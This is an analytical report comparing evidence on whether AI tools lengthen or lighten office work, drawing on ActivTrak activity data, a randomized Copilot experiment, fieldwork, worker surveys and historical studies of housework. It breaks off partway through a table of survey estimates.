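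This might explain the apparent reversal. To test it, ActivTrak would have to apply both rules to the same people and see whether the order of the tiers changes. But the tier rules can't explain why AI users had longer days than non-users, since someone who never uses AI is a non-user under either rule.

There may have been no reversal among AI users. Non-users' after-hours time was about 2 hours 25 minutes a day, and heavy users had 18 minutes more, or 2 hours 43 minutes. If that was 32.3% of heavy users' workday, their day lasted about 8.4 hours, the bottom of the range for AI users. The 9.1-hour days would then belong to light or regular users, and in both studies the heaviest users would have had shorter days than some more moderate ones. This estimate is rough because it combines group averages, but it is a reason to doubt that the people who used AI most worked the 90 extra minutes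 reported in headlines.

### Who counts as an AI user

The length of the counting period could explain much of the drop in the share of AI users, from 80% in the March 2026 report to about 43% in July. Someone who opens ChatGPT twice a year counts as an AI user for the full year but as a non-user in at least two of its quarters. By July's count, nearly half of March's "AI users" might have been non-users, which would change both groups in any comparison.

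In its July release, ActivTrak warned readers to compare its figures only within that report, not with data it had published earlier or at the same time. Its figures are hard to reconcile across reports. Non-users in the October study had longer workdays, at 7.6 hours, than Stage 2 users in the July study, at just under 7.1, even though both studies covered April to June. ActivTrak reported nearly 10 minutes a day in AI tools in its 2025 release, but the share of hours in the March 2026 report works out to three or four minutes, even though AI use had grown for another year.

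The workday gap between AI users and non-users was 8 minutes in the 2025 report and as much as 90 minutes in October 2026. The two figures can't show whether AI is lengthening the workday more over time, because they are based on different people and definitions, and the later one covers a narrower range of jobs.

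## Experiments and controlled studies of office software

ActivTrak's comparisons can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between people who use it and people who don't, but random assignment can. For example, an engineering firm might have 400 employees, 60 of whom are about to move into jobs with more email. If employees choose whether to use an AI tool, 50 of those 60 might take it up, and the users' email would rise because of their new jobs. If the firm instead draws lots for 200 licences, usually between 23 and 37 of the 60 will get one, so the new jobs will increase email among both users and non-users.

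A lottery roughly evens out other differences between the groups too, such as ambition, typing speed and anything nobody thought to record. Chance still leaves some imbalance, but less in larger groups. The lottery also fixes the starting date, so people can't choose to start using the tool when their inbox fills up.

### The Copilot field experiment

The Copilot study by Dillon and colleagues used lotteries of this kind at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Copilot can summarize a long email thread in Outlook, draft a reply or list what people agreed to in a Teams meeting.

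Each firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licences at the time. It had to allocate at least 50 of them at random and recruit at least two workers for each licence in the draw. The lotteries put 3,684 workers in the Copilot group and 3,453 in the comparison group, according to a summary of the study by Dillon and colleagues. The firms kept to the allocation for six months, and Microsoft's software recorded what both groups did before and after the allocation began.

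Nobody had to use the tool. In the first weeks 55% of licence holders used it, but in the last two months only about 37% did in a given week. One in ten licence holders never opened it.

Leaving out people who didn't use their Copilot licences would reintroduce selection bias, because those who did may have had different jobs or habits. Dillon and colleagues therefore compared everyone in the licence group with everyone in the comparison group, which gives the effect of being offered the tool. They then scaled up the result to estimate the effect of using it. For example, if 70 out of 100 people use the tool because they were offered it, and the average saving across all 100 is 1.4 hours, then users saved an average of 2 hours each, provided that an unused licence has no effect.

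### Email, documents and meetings

Participants had been spending an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. In the latest version of the paper, workers offered a Copilot licence spent about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, or 12%. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* puts the saving at about 2 hours, or 17%, for those who actually used Copilot, who made up 80% of the licence group in the second half of the trial. Time spent working outside regular hours also fell, by about 15 minutes a week for everyone offered a licence and 22 minutes for users.

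The May 2025 version of the paper estimated that regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. The calculation attributed the whole group's saving to them. Someone who used Copilot one week in three probably saved some time too, in which case 3.6 hours is too high. The estimate for everyone offered Copilot hardly changed between the versions, so it is safer to quote.

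The May version also has the most detail on other kinds of work.

| Weekly average | Before | Effect of the offer | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 h | +1.4 h | +4.0 h |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1* | −0.2* |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 h | +5 min* | +11 min* |
| Time in Word | 1.6 h | +7 min* | +14 min* |
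| Word documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03* | +0.07* |

*Too small to distinguish from chance.

People with Copilot answered about as many emails as before in less time. The latest version of the study found no significant change in time spent in meetings or writing documents, which does not fit the expectation that AI increases every kind of work.

The clearest sign of faster writing came from documents with more than one author. These took 12 days to finish on average, and workers who were offered the AI tool finished theirs about 42 hours sooner. Documents with one author took as long as before.

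The result for meetings is odd, because people used Copilot in Teams more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations. Better meeting notes might make meetings more useful, so that people hold more of them and use up the time they save. Or workers may be unable to shorten meetings that other people attend, whereas they can change how they handle their email without asking anyone. They favour the second explanation, partly because the kinds of meetings people attended changed little. Workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do without coordinating with others.

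The Copilot study's measure of time in blocks without email has little in common with ActivTrak's measure of focus time, so the increase in the first does not necessarily contradict ActivTrak's finding that AI users lost focus time. ActivTrak counts an hour spent clearing an inbox as focus time, while the Copilot study treats it as interrupting a block. ActivTrak counts an hour of Teams chat as collaboration, but that hour can be part of an email-free block in the Copilot study. Someone who moved an hour of discussion from email to chat would therefore lose focus time in ActivTrak's data and gain email-free time in the Copilot study.

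Microsoft sells Copilot, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its marketing team recruited the firms, and three of the four authors worked for the company. Dillon and colleagues disclose that Microsoft reviewed the paper for privacy but that they had full discretion over the results. The lottery also made the comparison harder to bias, since nobody could pick the people most likely to benefit. A company seeking an advertisement would also have been unlikely to report that its tool saved no time in meetings. Still, Microsoft chose to test a new product at firms that wanted to try it, and firms with less interest might have seen smaller savings.

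### Two papers, one experiment

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, January 2025) covers an earlier stage of the same trial as the later paper, with 56 firms and just over 6,000 workers, so its agreement with that paper isn't independent confirmation.

Its email figures are much smaller because it measured only the time people spent reading messages. The comparison group read email for 2.8 hours a week. Workers with a licence read for 12 minutes less (7%), and those who used Copilot read for 31 minutes less (18%). They opened about 9 fewer messages a week, out of 164, and spent a few seconds less on each.

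The two papers also differ on documents. The January analysis found that workers with a licence started about 5% more Word documents. The later paper found no clear increase in the number they completed. It added more firms and used a stricter statistical test, which accounted for colleagues at the same firm tending to change together and for the number of outcomes examined. Small effects often disappear under such a test, so the extra documents are weak evidence of a bigger workload.

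### Older tools and newer trials

These results describe an early version of Copilot. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of Copilot use, dates the tool's general release to businesses to 1 November 2023, so the first firms joined the experiment before most companies could buy it. AI models have improved greatly since then. Better models could save more time on each email, but they could also make it much easier to produce work that nobody would have attempted in 2023.

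People may be starting to use Copilot's chat window more for writing. In a sample of 175,274 prompts from February 2026, Counts and colleagues found that nearly a quarter were requests to edit text. During the summer of 2025, the share of prompts seeking information had fallen, while the share related to content and communication had grown. If people increasingly use AI to write and less to look things up, more of its output will reach other people. But these records exclude the use of Copilot directly inside Outlook and Word, and they don't include how long anyone worked.

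The British government's Department for Business and Trade ran a later trial from October to December 2024. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest at random to get a representative mix of staff. Unlike the randomisation in the Microsoft experiment, this doesn't by itself create a matching group without the tool. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that employees were largely satisfied and that the evaluation found no evidence of productivity gains.

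Satisfied users can overestimate how much a tool helps them. In Microsoft's (2024) laboratory experiments, Copilot users said it had saved them 36 minutes, but they were only 12 minutes faster than people working without it.

A more recent pilot at a US state transportation department asked staff how they expected to use Copilot and then how they had used it. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) found that, among staff whose opinion of the tool stayed the same or improved, 83% expected to use it for communication and 84% later reported doing so. Use for charts and presentations fell further short of expectations. People do therefore use the tool for email and similar writing, but the survey doesn't show whether they now spend less time on it.

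### Counting actions instead of minutes

Microsoft Research has also studied Copilot without randomly assigning access to it, publishing a difference-in-differences analysis of Microsoft 365 records in 2026. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI*, heavy users' actions in productivity applications rose by 21.2% and their communication actions by 7.1%.

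"Heavy" here means more than 100 uses in 20 weeks, or just over one per working day. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that Microsoft defines a "power user" as someone who has used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks and averages at least 15 actions a week, about three times the study's threshold for heavy use. Microsoft's "actions" may not be equivalent to the study's "uses", but the heavy users were probably not extreme cases.

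An action is an event in the software, presumably such as editing a file or sending a message, and it has no fixed length. If a grant writer makes 100 edits in five hours without Copilot and 121 edits in four hours with it, she performs 21% more actions in 20% less time. When actions rise by 21.2%, total time falls if the average action takes at least 18% less time than before. For communication actions, which rose by 7.1%, the average action needs to take only 7% less time.

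The result is therefore consistent with people working less, the same or more. It does suggest busier hours, because if the heavy users' working time stayed the same, they did about a fifth more document activity in it. That gives ActivTrak's word "density" some support from a study with a comparison group. The result doesn't show whether the hours felt harder, since the tool may have done much of the work behind each action.

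The design's weakness is how it identifies heavy users. As with ActivTrak's adopters, a demanding project can raise both someone's AI use and their other activity, and comparing them with colleagues who didn't have that project won't remove the effect. The 21.2% may therefore include some work that would have happened anyway. The experiment doesn't have this problem, and it found no clear increase in completed documents, but people could well make more edits without completing more documents.

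### Why email doubled in one study and fell in another

The studies disagree most sharply about email, which ActivTrak found had doubled.

| Source | Comparison | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak, March 2026 | Same people before and after adopting AI | Time in email software | +104% |
| Dillon and colleagues, latest version | Random offer of Copilot | Outlook sessions | −12% with the offer, −17% among users |
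| *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* | Same experiment, fewer firms | Time reading email | −7% with the offer, −18% among users |
| Microsoft Research, 2026 | Heavy users against other workers | Communication actions | +7.1% |

Random assignment is the most obvious difference between the first row and the second, but it would have to explain a large gap. If AI cut the email time of ActivTrak's adopters by 17%, as it did among Copilot users, something else must have raised that time by about 146% to produce the total increase of 104%. A new job could raise one person's email time that much, but job changes, busy projects and similar events seem unlikely to have done so for the average of 10,584 people, unless most of them started with very little email or ActivTrak averaged each person's percentage change.

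The lottery also selected a different kind of user. People who seek out ChatGPT may want to get more done, and will perhaps write to more clients once writing is easy, while people who receive a licence in a draw may just want to clear their inboxes. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the experiment because half of the participants would not get a licence. AI could therefore in principle lengthen email time for eager users and shorten it for everyone else, in which case both studies would be right about the people they followed.

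The tools also differed. Copilot works inside Outlook and can summarize a thread there, whereas ChatGPT in a browser has access only to what the user pastes into it. That might explain a smaller saving from ChatGPT, but hardly a doubling of email time. The doubling is even stranger because ActivTrak doesn't count minutes spent drafting a message in ChatGPT as email, so moving the drafting to a browser should have lowered the recorded figure.

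The comparison group in the experiment could also use ChatGPT, so the experiment measured the effect of adding Copilot to whatever AI people already had. If ChatGPT had increased everyone's email by the same amount, the experiment would not have detected it, because the increase would have been the same in both groups. There is no sign that this happened, but the result applies only to Copilot, not to AI in general.

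ActivTrak's adopters started using AI during a period that overlaps with the experiment, so many people in both studies were probably using tools of the same generation. Timing therefore explains less of the difference between the studies than one might expect. ActivTrak could check whether the increase was larger among adopters who started in 2025, when the models were better.

The way each study measures email time matters more. In the Copilot study, an Outlook session starts when someone opens a message and continues as long as they open another within 15 minutes. If an auditor opened five messages at 12-minute intervals, read each for a minute and worked on a spreadsheet in between, the study would count about 50 minutes of email. If she opened all five in a row, it would count about 5 minutes. ActivTrak, which tracks the active window, would count 5 minutes in both cases.

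Some of the saving in the experiment may therefore come from people handling their email in fewer sessions. The May version found that regular Copilot users did this. It estimated that the offer cut session time by 77 minutes a week, while the January analysis found that reading time fell by only 12 minutes. Faster writing could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Having fewer interruptions is a benefit, but it doesn't mean that people worked 77 minutes less.

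The session rule may also miss some new work. A session starts when a person opens a message, so someone who spends 40 minutes writing new emails without opening any may not be counted as in a session for most of that time. ActivTrak would count all 40 minutes. If AI mainly led people to start new conversations, ActivTrak's measure would detect that better.

Even so, differences in measurement can't easily explain why one result is a doubling and the other a fall. Reading time fell however people arranged their day, and they replied to about as many conversations as before, so a doubling would require a huge increase in newly written email.

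The gap looks smaller in minutes than in percentages. The 1.4 hours a week in the experiment is about 17 minutes a working day. If ActivTrak's adopters started with 10 minutes of email a day, their increase was also about 10 minutes, and the two results are less than half an hour apart. The adopters can't have started near the experiment's average of 2 hours 20 minutes a day, since doubling that would mean 4 hours 45 minutes.

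Differences between the firms studied may explain some of the remaining difference in results. Microsoft invited only very large, mostly multinational companies, where email already took up more than a quarter of the working week. ActivTrak's subset may include many smaller firms. An office manager at a small business who finishes the invoices early can easily start on the marketing newsletter, but an employee of a multinational may have to ask several people before taking on other work. Even the direction of an effect can vary by employer. In the January analysis of the Copilot experiment, about as many firms had significant increases in meeting time as had significant decreases.

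The experiment deserves much more weight than ActivTrak's table on whether giving people an AI tool makes them spend longer on email, because it had a comparison group and published definitions and margins of error. It doesn't refute ActivTrak's finding for small companies, for enthusiasts or for the tools of 2026. But anyone who claims that AI doubles the time people spend on email has to explain why it didn't in 66 firms where a lottery decided who got the tool.

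The experiment did not establish how people used the time they saved. Most of the saving came during regular working hours, and the researchers detected no increase in time spent in Teams meetings or Word. The time may have gone to spreadsheets, phone calls, other software or longer breaks.

### When colleagues receive the extra output

Experiments that give a tool to individuals miss its effects on other people. This matters a great deal for email, because the messages one person sends add to what others have to read. A hypothetical company of 100 people shows how misleading the results can be.

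Suppose a company of 100 people gives an AI tool to ten employees chosen at random. Each day, each of the ten spends 17 fewer minutes on their own email but sends one extra message to ten colleagues, who each need two minutes to read it. That adds 100 readings a day, an average of one per person in the company.

| Change in email time per day | Users | Non-users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people have the tool | −15 min | +2 min | −17 min |
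| All 100 people have the tool | +3 min | – | – |

The experiment correctly shows a saving of 17 minutes when the two groups are compared, but the company is already losing time overall. The ten users save a combined 170 minutes a day, while the extra messages take up 200 minutes across the whole staff. If the company then buys the tool for everyone, each person receives ten extra messages a day, and email time rises by 3 minutes instead of falling by 17.

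The Copilot experiment was open to this error because few people had the tool. The median participant had only one close colleague with a licence. Dillon and colleagues looked for harm to close coworkers and found none. Users also didn't reply to more conversations, so there is no evidence that they were overloading others with email. The email savings were similar whether participants had more or fewer colleagues with licences, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

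ActivTrak's adopters worked where AI use was more common. By 2025, 80% of the employees it monitored used AI, so some of the extra email its adopters handled may have come from other people using AI. That would be a real effect of AI on workload, and an experiment on scattered individuals would tend to miss it. But it would not result from the person's own adoption, and a colleague who never used ChatGPT would get the same extra messages.

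To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign whole offices or companies, giving the tool to everyone in some and to nobody in the others. Such a trial needs many more people, because 40 offices provide only 40 independent cases however many employees they have. Researchers would also have to keep staff in the offices without the tool from using ChatGPT on their own, which was already difficult in 2023.

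## Interviews and fieldwork on where saved time goes

The Copilot experiment measured how much less time people spent on email, but not what they did instead. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, watched and interviewed employees at one American technology company to see how AI changed their work. They published their first results in February 2026 in the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

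### Eight months at one company

The researchers studied an unnamed company with about 200 employees, which paid for subscriptions to commercial AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. From April to December 2025 they observed staff in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews in engineering, product, design, research and operations. Ye told Counts that the researchers began without a hypothesis about whether AI adds or removes work. In interviews she asked people to walk her through their work, including what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before.

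Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People described this as "just trying things", but the experiments made their jobs bigger, and some of the work might otherwise have justified hiring someone.

People also worked during their breaks. Many typed prompts at lunch, during meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent a last prompt just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot hardly felt like working, but some people later noticed their breaks were no longer restful.

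The third change was multitasking. Engineers wrote code by hand while an AI tool produced another version, or ran several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) at once. They felt they had a partner, but they kept having to check on it. One engineer had expected to work less but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

The fieldwork can explain changes that ActivTrak's data only records. For example, an observer can see that a designer's chat time went up because she had started writing code and needed an engineer's help. The fieldwork also shows that extra work can appear without managers ordering it, a possibility that Mauch's remark about "repurposed" capacity had left open.

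Ranganathan and Ye's study can't show how common these changes are. They write that AI tools "consistently intensified" work, but they describe how many people were affected only with words like "many" and "some". They had no comparison group without AI, so a growing company or a big product launch could have produced some of the same changes. They also seem to have relied largely on people's memories of what work was like before AI.

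Extra work was also easy to find at the company. A designer at a software firm always has another feature to try, while a call-centre worker who clears the queue has to wait for the next call. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT paper on more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, covers a much wider range of jobs but still describes AI's effect on the quality of those jobs as largely unclear.

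Some readers overestimated the size of the Berkeley study. Willison (2026), a software developer who found it matched his own experience of AI as productive but exhausting, called it a study of 200 employees. The company had 200 employees, and the interviews probably covered about a fifth of them. Ranganathan and Ye call their research "in progress", and no full paper seems to have followed.

### How a saving disappears

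The total time someone spends on a kind of work is the number of tasks multiplied by the time each one takes. A recruiter who writes 20 candidate reports a week at 30 minutes each spends 10 hours on them. If AI cuts each report by 30%, to 21 minutes, the same 20 take 7 hours. But if she now writes 29 reports, because her managers like them or she starts covering weaker candidates too, she spends 10 hours 9 minutes, slightly more than before.

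The break-even point for a saving *s* is an increase in tasks of *s*/(1 − *s*). For 30% that is 0.3/0.7, or 43%.

| Time saved per task | Increase in tasks that uses it up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

Extra work can therefore easily use up a small time saving, but a large one is much harder to use up. If a report takes a fifth as long as before, the recruiter has to write five times as many to fill the same hours.

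Whether she does depends on how much the number of tasks grows when each one takes less time. If the number of tasks is proportional to *t*^(−*e*), where *t* is the time per task, total time is proportional to *t*^(1−*e*). If each task takes 30% less time and *e* = 0.5, the number of tasks rises by 20% and total time falls by 16%. If *e* = 1.5, the number of tasks rises by 71% and total time rises by 20%. Economists call the first case a rebound effect and the second the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient process uses more of a resource.

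*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies this reasoning to software. When code becomes cheap, it can be worth writing a program for one person or for a temporary need, which would once have cost too much. The paper treats the size of that extra demand as an open empirical question. Making a task cheaper makes more tasks possible, but *e* need not be greater than 1.

### Who does the checking

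The calculation also has to include the time people spend instructing the AI tool and checking the result. Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Relief*, surveyed 44 software practitioners at nine organizations. More than half estimated that AI saved them at least four hours a week. But 34% found prompting difficult and time-consuming, and 36% said that excessive rounds of revision required more review or control. Dasanayake and colleagues conclude that effort moves from producing work to supervising it, but say they can't tell whether total effort rises or falls.

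Checking AI output often falls to someone other than the person who generated it. At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, engineers reviewed, corrected and finished code that colleagues had made with AI, and coached those colleagues in Slack threads and at their desks.

Whether this adds work overall depends on what would have happened without AI. For example, a small change to a web page might take an engineer two hours. If a designer makes it with AI in one hour and the engineer spends 30 minutes checking it, the designer has an extra hour of work. The company saves half an hour overall if the engineer would otherwise have made the change, but spends an extra hour and a half if nobody would have.

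Checking is also easy for employers to overlook. In July 2026 the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab held two workshops, one for mid-level professionals and one for senior leaders. Husler reports in *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women* that participants described new tasks, such as reviewing AI output, training staff and coordinating between teams, that were often missing from job descriptions and performance reviews. The researchers called this "glue work", and middle managers frequently said they did it. Some executives wondered whether companies using AI would still need middle managers.

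### Rising expectations

Once people work faster, others get used to it. At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, this happened mostly without explicit demands, as employees saw what their colleagues were getting done. Ye described to Counts a cycle in which greater capability leads to more output, which raises expectations and creates pressure to produce still more.

Elsewhere, managers asked for more work. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) analyzed written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. One reported that bosses who thought AI made everything faster were "giving me more work to do in less time." Another had taken over data science work after layoffs, which the respondent attributed to AI. That extra work came from staff cuts, and layoffs for any other reason might have had the same effect.

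In the same survey, 59 of the 121 described AI as creating additional work or intensifying demands. They were answering a question about an experience, if any, in which AI had made the job "more difficult, frustrating, overwhelming, or stressful". Someone whom AI saves ten hours a week can still remember a frustrating afternoon of debugging, so the result doesn't show that AI increased the workload of half the profession. Even with that wording, 13 people reported no such difficulty, and some of them said AI had made their work easier.

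### What each mechanism would leave in the records

These explanations make different predictions about activity records, which is useful because employers already have the data.

| Mechanism | What should change | Whose records |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper tasks invite more tasks | Time in software outside a person's usual job | AI users, soon after adoption |
| Work fills breaks | Shorter gaps without activity; AI use at lunch and in the evening | AI users |
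| Several tasks run at once | More switching; shorter focused sessions | AI users |
| Output needs reading and checking | Time in email, chat and review tools | Colleagues, including non-users |
| Expectations rise | Gradual growth in active time or hours | Whole teams, months later |

The doubling of email and chat time that ActivTrak reported could fit the first mechanism, if adopters wrote to more people, or the fourth, if their colleagues had adopted AI too. A before-and-after average can't separate the two. A monthly chart could, since new tasks should appear soon after adoption, while expectations take time to build. Comparing sent and received messages would also help, because people who take on more work should send more, while people swamped by colleagues' output should mainly receive more.

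The first mechanism also implies that time on the original task will usually fall unless people do much more of it, but ActivTrak reported no category in which time fell.

### Fatigue from supervising AI

Activity records don't reliably show how tiring work is, perhaps most clearly when the work is supervising AI. Under ActivTrak's default settings, a programmer who watches an AI agent for 20 minutes without touching the keyboard is recorded as active for at most five minutes, however closely she is concentrating.

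For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time employees of large US companies about their AI use, their work and their state of mind. People whose AI work needed a lot of direct monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose AI work needed little. People who said AI had increased their workload were also more fatigued.

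The researchers described "AI brain fry" at the end of the survey, to avoid influencing earlier answers, and asked whether people had ever experienced it. Of those who used AI at work, 14% said yes, a figure unrelated to the 14% for mental effort. The share ranged from 6% in legal jobs to 26% in marketing. Those who said yes scored 33% higher than other AI users on decision fatigue and 39% higher on how often they made major errors. Of those who said yes, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of other AI users.

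Six out of seven AI users said they had never experienced this fatigue. Burleigh nevertheless described employees at tech-forward workplaces as "overwhelmed" and said that reported productivity "plummeted" among people with four or more AI tools, whereas Bedard and colleagues wrote that it "dipped". Answering yes could mean anything from one bad day to a constant problem. The question also required people to judge for themselves whether excessive AI use had caused their fatigue.

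The survey questioned workers at only one point in time, so it can't show that supervising AI caused the exhaustion. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes the workers most at risk as early adopters with several tools or agents, and Bedard said the researchers had noticed the problem among people known as high performers. Such people may have the most demanding jobs with or without AI. BCG also advises companies on adopting AI, and the article recommends putting 70% of the effort of an AI transformation into people and processes, which is work consultants sell.

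In a result that received less attention, however, people who used AI to cut a substantial amount of routine work had burnout scores 15% lower than those who didn't, though their mental fatigue was no lower. Burnout questions deal mostly with emotional and physical exhaustion, while mental fatigue comes from overtaxed attention and memory. An accountant could therefore feel less burned out after handing data entry to an AI tool but still be mentally tired from checking its entries.

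### Email and washing machines

Newport fears that AI will repeat the history of email. Sending an email was easier than faxing or leaving a voicemail, so people sent far more messages, and their days filled with back-and-forth that felt productive. He suspects that office workers now have the same kind of back-and-forth with chatbots, refining text and producing memos and slides that are often too sloppy to use. In his account, front-office computers, mobile devices and video calls also made people busier without leading to more valuable work.

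The comparison works well for output that other people have to read, since email made messages faster to send but not to read. But AI can shorten reading too, as in the Copilot experiment, where people with the tool spent less time reading email. Newport also gives no figures for the earlier technologies, and admits that it isn't clear why AI is having the effects ActivTrak reported.

Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, on household appliances, reports that American housewives in 1960, 1970 and 1980 worked about as many hours as their mothers and grandmothers had between 1910 and 1930. The early studies, most of them small, found an average of 50 to 60 hours a week. A washing machine shortens a load of laundry, so other housework must have taken up the time.

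Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, later linked old time diaries with modern surveys and estimated that housework by women of working age fell by about 6 hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 hours by 2005. Men's time rose by 13 hours a week over the whole period. Both accounts can be right, because the earlier one covers housewives and Ramey's covers all women of working age, more and more of whom had paid jobs.

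The answer also depends on what counts as housework. Time spent on cooking, dishwashing and laundry, which appliances made easier, clearly fell. But Daminger explains in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that the average time per person rose by two hours over the century once shopping, household finances and care for children and the elderly are included.

Housewives worked the extra hours even though no manager gave them more work when the washing was done. Most of the fall in women's hours came after 1965, which suggests that an early result may not last. An eight-month study of AI, or a comparison of the 180 days before and after adoption, can't show what people's working habits will be in the long run.

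### When people want to do more

Having more work doesn't necessarily make a job worse. Ranganathan and Ye's evidence supports this, since people at the company took on extra tasks because AI made them possible and often rewarding. A researcher who can fix a bug herself, after waiting months for an engineer, may be busier and happier, and her employer gets a better product.

Ranganathan and Ye reply that workload grows unnoticed, and that tired people make more mistakes, produce worse work and eventually leave. Ye found that people described momentum while using AI but sometimes said they felt stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole, which is evidence of strain. But the article gives no figures for errors, quality or resignations, so its warnings about those are predictions. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the researchers "found" the focus on productivity could potentially lower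 the quality of work, which presents a prediction as a result.

AI does not always make work feel heavier, either. In the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), programmers rated their workload lower when they used either a coding assistant's chat or its in-code suggestions than when they worked without the assistant. When they used both together, the advantage largely disappeared, perhaps because they had to switch between the two. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) makes a similar distinction, citing earlier research in which some tools changed the mix of people's work and others changed only its volume.

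The best evidence that work doesn't always expand to fill saved time comes from South Korea. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Recent AI users reported spending 3.8% less time actively working, but the time they saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with changes in their output. Suh and Oh conclude that people took most of the gain as leisure during working hours, the opposite of what happened to breaks at the company the Berkeley researchers studied.

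Their figures account for only part of the saved time. If active work filled 85% of the paid day, cutting it by 3.8% would free about 3% of the day, but the share of time spent on leisure at work rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Some people may have gone home earlier. The figures are also based on workers' own estimates of what AI had changed, and people who feel they have spare time may not notice the small extra tasks they have taken on.

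Suh and Oh suggest that many salaried workers have fixed output targets, so they can rest when they finish early. That would explain much of the difference between the two studies, because staff at a technology company with an endless list of features to build have no such stopping point. If so, the same AI tool might lighten one job and intensify another in the same workplace.

Workers seem to value both saving time and getting more done, but they seem to value saving time more. A 10% saving in time was correlated with a rise in job satisfaction of about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to +5, while a 10% increase in output was correlated with a rise of 0.07 points.

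Extra work that starts as a choice can become an expectation. A designer who writes code for fun in March may find by September that her manager expects it. In the BCG survey, mental fatigue was 12% higher among people who felt their organization would expect more work from them because of AI. One software developer, commenting on Newport's post, said that tasks that once took him a week now take an hour, but he still works about the same hours because his employer expects it.

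The researchers give employers opposite advice. Ranganathan and Ye want companies to protect breaks, hold back updates that aren't urgent and agree on when to stop using AI. Suh and Oh think companies will probably need performance incentives and redesigned jobs to get workers to use the saved time to produce more instead of resting.

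## Surveys of time saved and the promise of lighter work

Ranganathan and Ye observed technology workers, and Suh and Oh surveyed South Koreans. Both groups finished tasks faster with AI but used the saved time very differently. Most AI users also say it makes them faster, and in surveys from 2025 and 2026 their estimates of the time saved each week range from under an hour to more than a full working day. ActivTrak presented its records as a correction to such optimism, but people have used "lighter work" to mean several things.

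### Faster tasks, better work, shorter hours

The promise of lighter work can mean that tasks will take less time, that people will have time for better work, or that they will work fewer hours. If a tool halves the time a payroll clerk needs for each payslip, but she then spends her afternoons chasing overdue expense claims until half past five, her task takes less time but she gets neither better work nor a shorter day.

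Software companies mostly promise faster tasks, which their products can deliver directly. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, reported in June 2025 that professionals expected AI to free up five hours a week, or nearly 240 hours a year. Altemus quotes this forecast in her post on ActivTrak's blog, under the prediction that AI would free up time for "high-value tasks". The forecast as she quotes it doesn't specify what people would do with the hours.

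In a May 2025 announcement, republished as Georgia CEO's *New Hubstaff Report Reveals* (2025), Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, wrote that AI was giving professionals "more time for meaningful, high-impact work".

Gil names several technology leaders who have suggested that AI could one day shorten the working week, including Zoom's Eric Yuan, who raised the idea of a three- or four-day week, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. In the *Fortune* article *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*, Royle reports that the investor Mark Cuban predicted the smartest companies would cut an hour from the workday without cutting pay. Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, told the magazine that a shorter week isn't coming.

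In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay or benefits. Sanders argued that the gains from AI should benefit working families, "not just a handful of billionaires and corporate CEOs". Employers have a reason not to shorten the week themselves. If staff finish in 32 hours what used to take 40, the company can get another eight hours of work for the same wages.

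### How much time workers say they save

The best-known estimate, 40 to 60 minutes saved a day, comes from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). A London School of Economics press release, *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* (2025), gives a higher one. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), and BCG (2026) and Zoom surveyed office workers. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) covers a Hubstaff poll and a US Census Bureau survey.

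| Survey | Date | People | Time they say AI saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSE, with the consultancy Protiviti | October 2025 | Nearly 3,000 workers and 240 executives | 7.5 hours a week, among AI users |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies | 40–60 minutes per active day |
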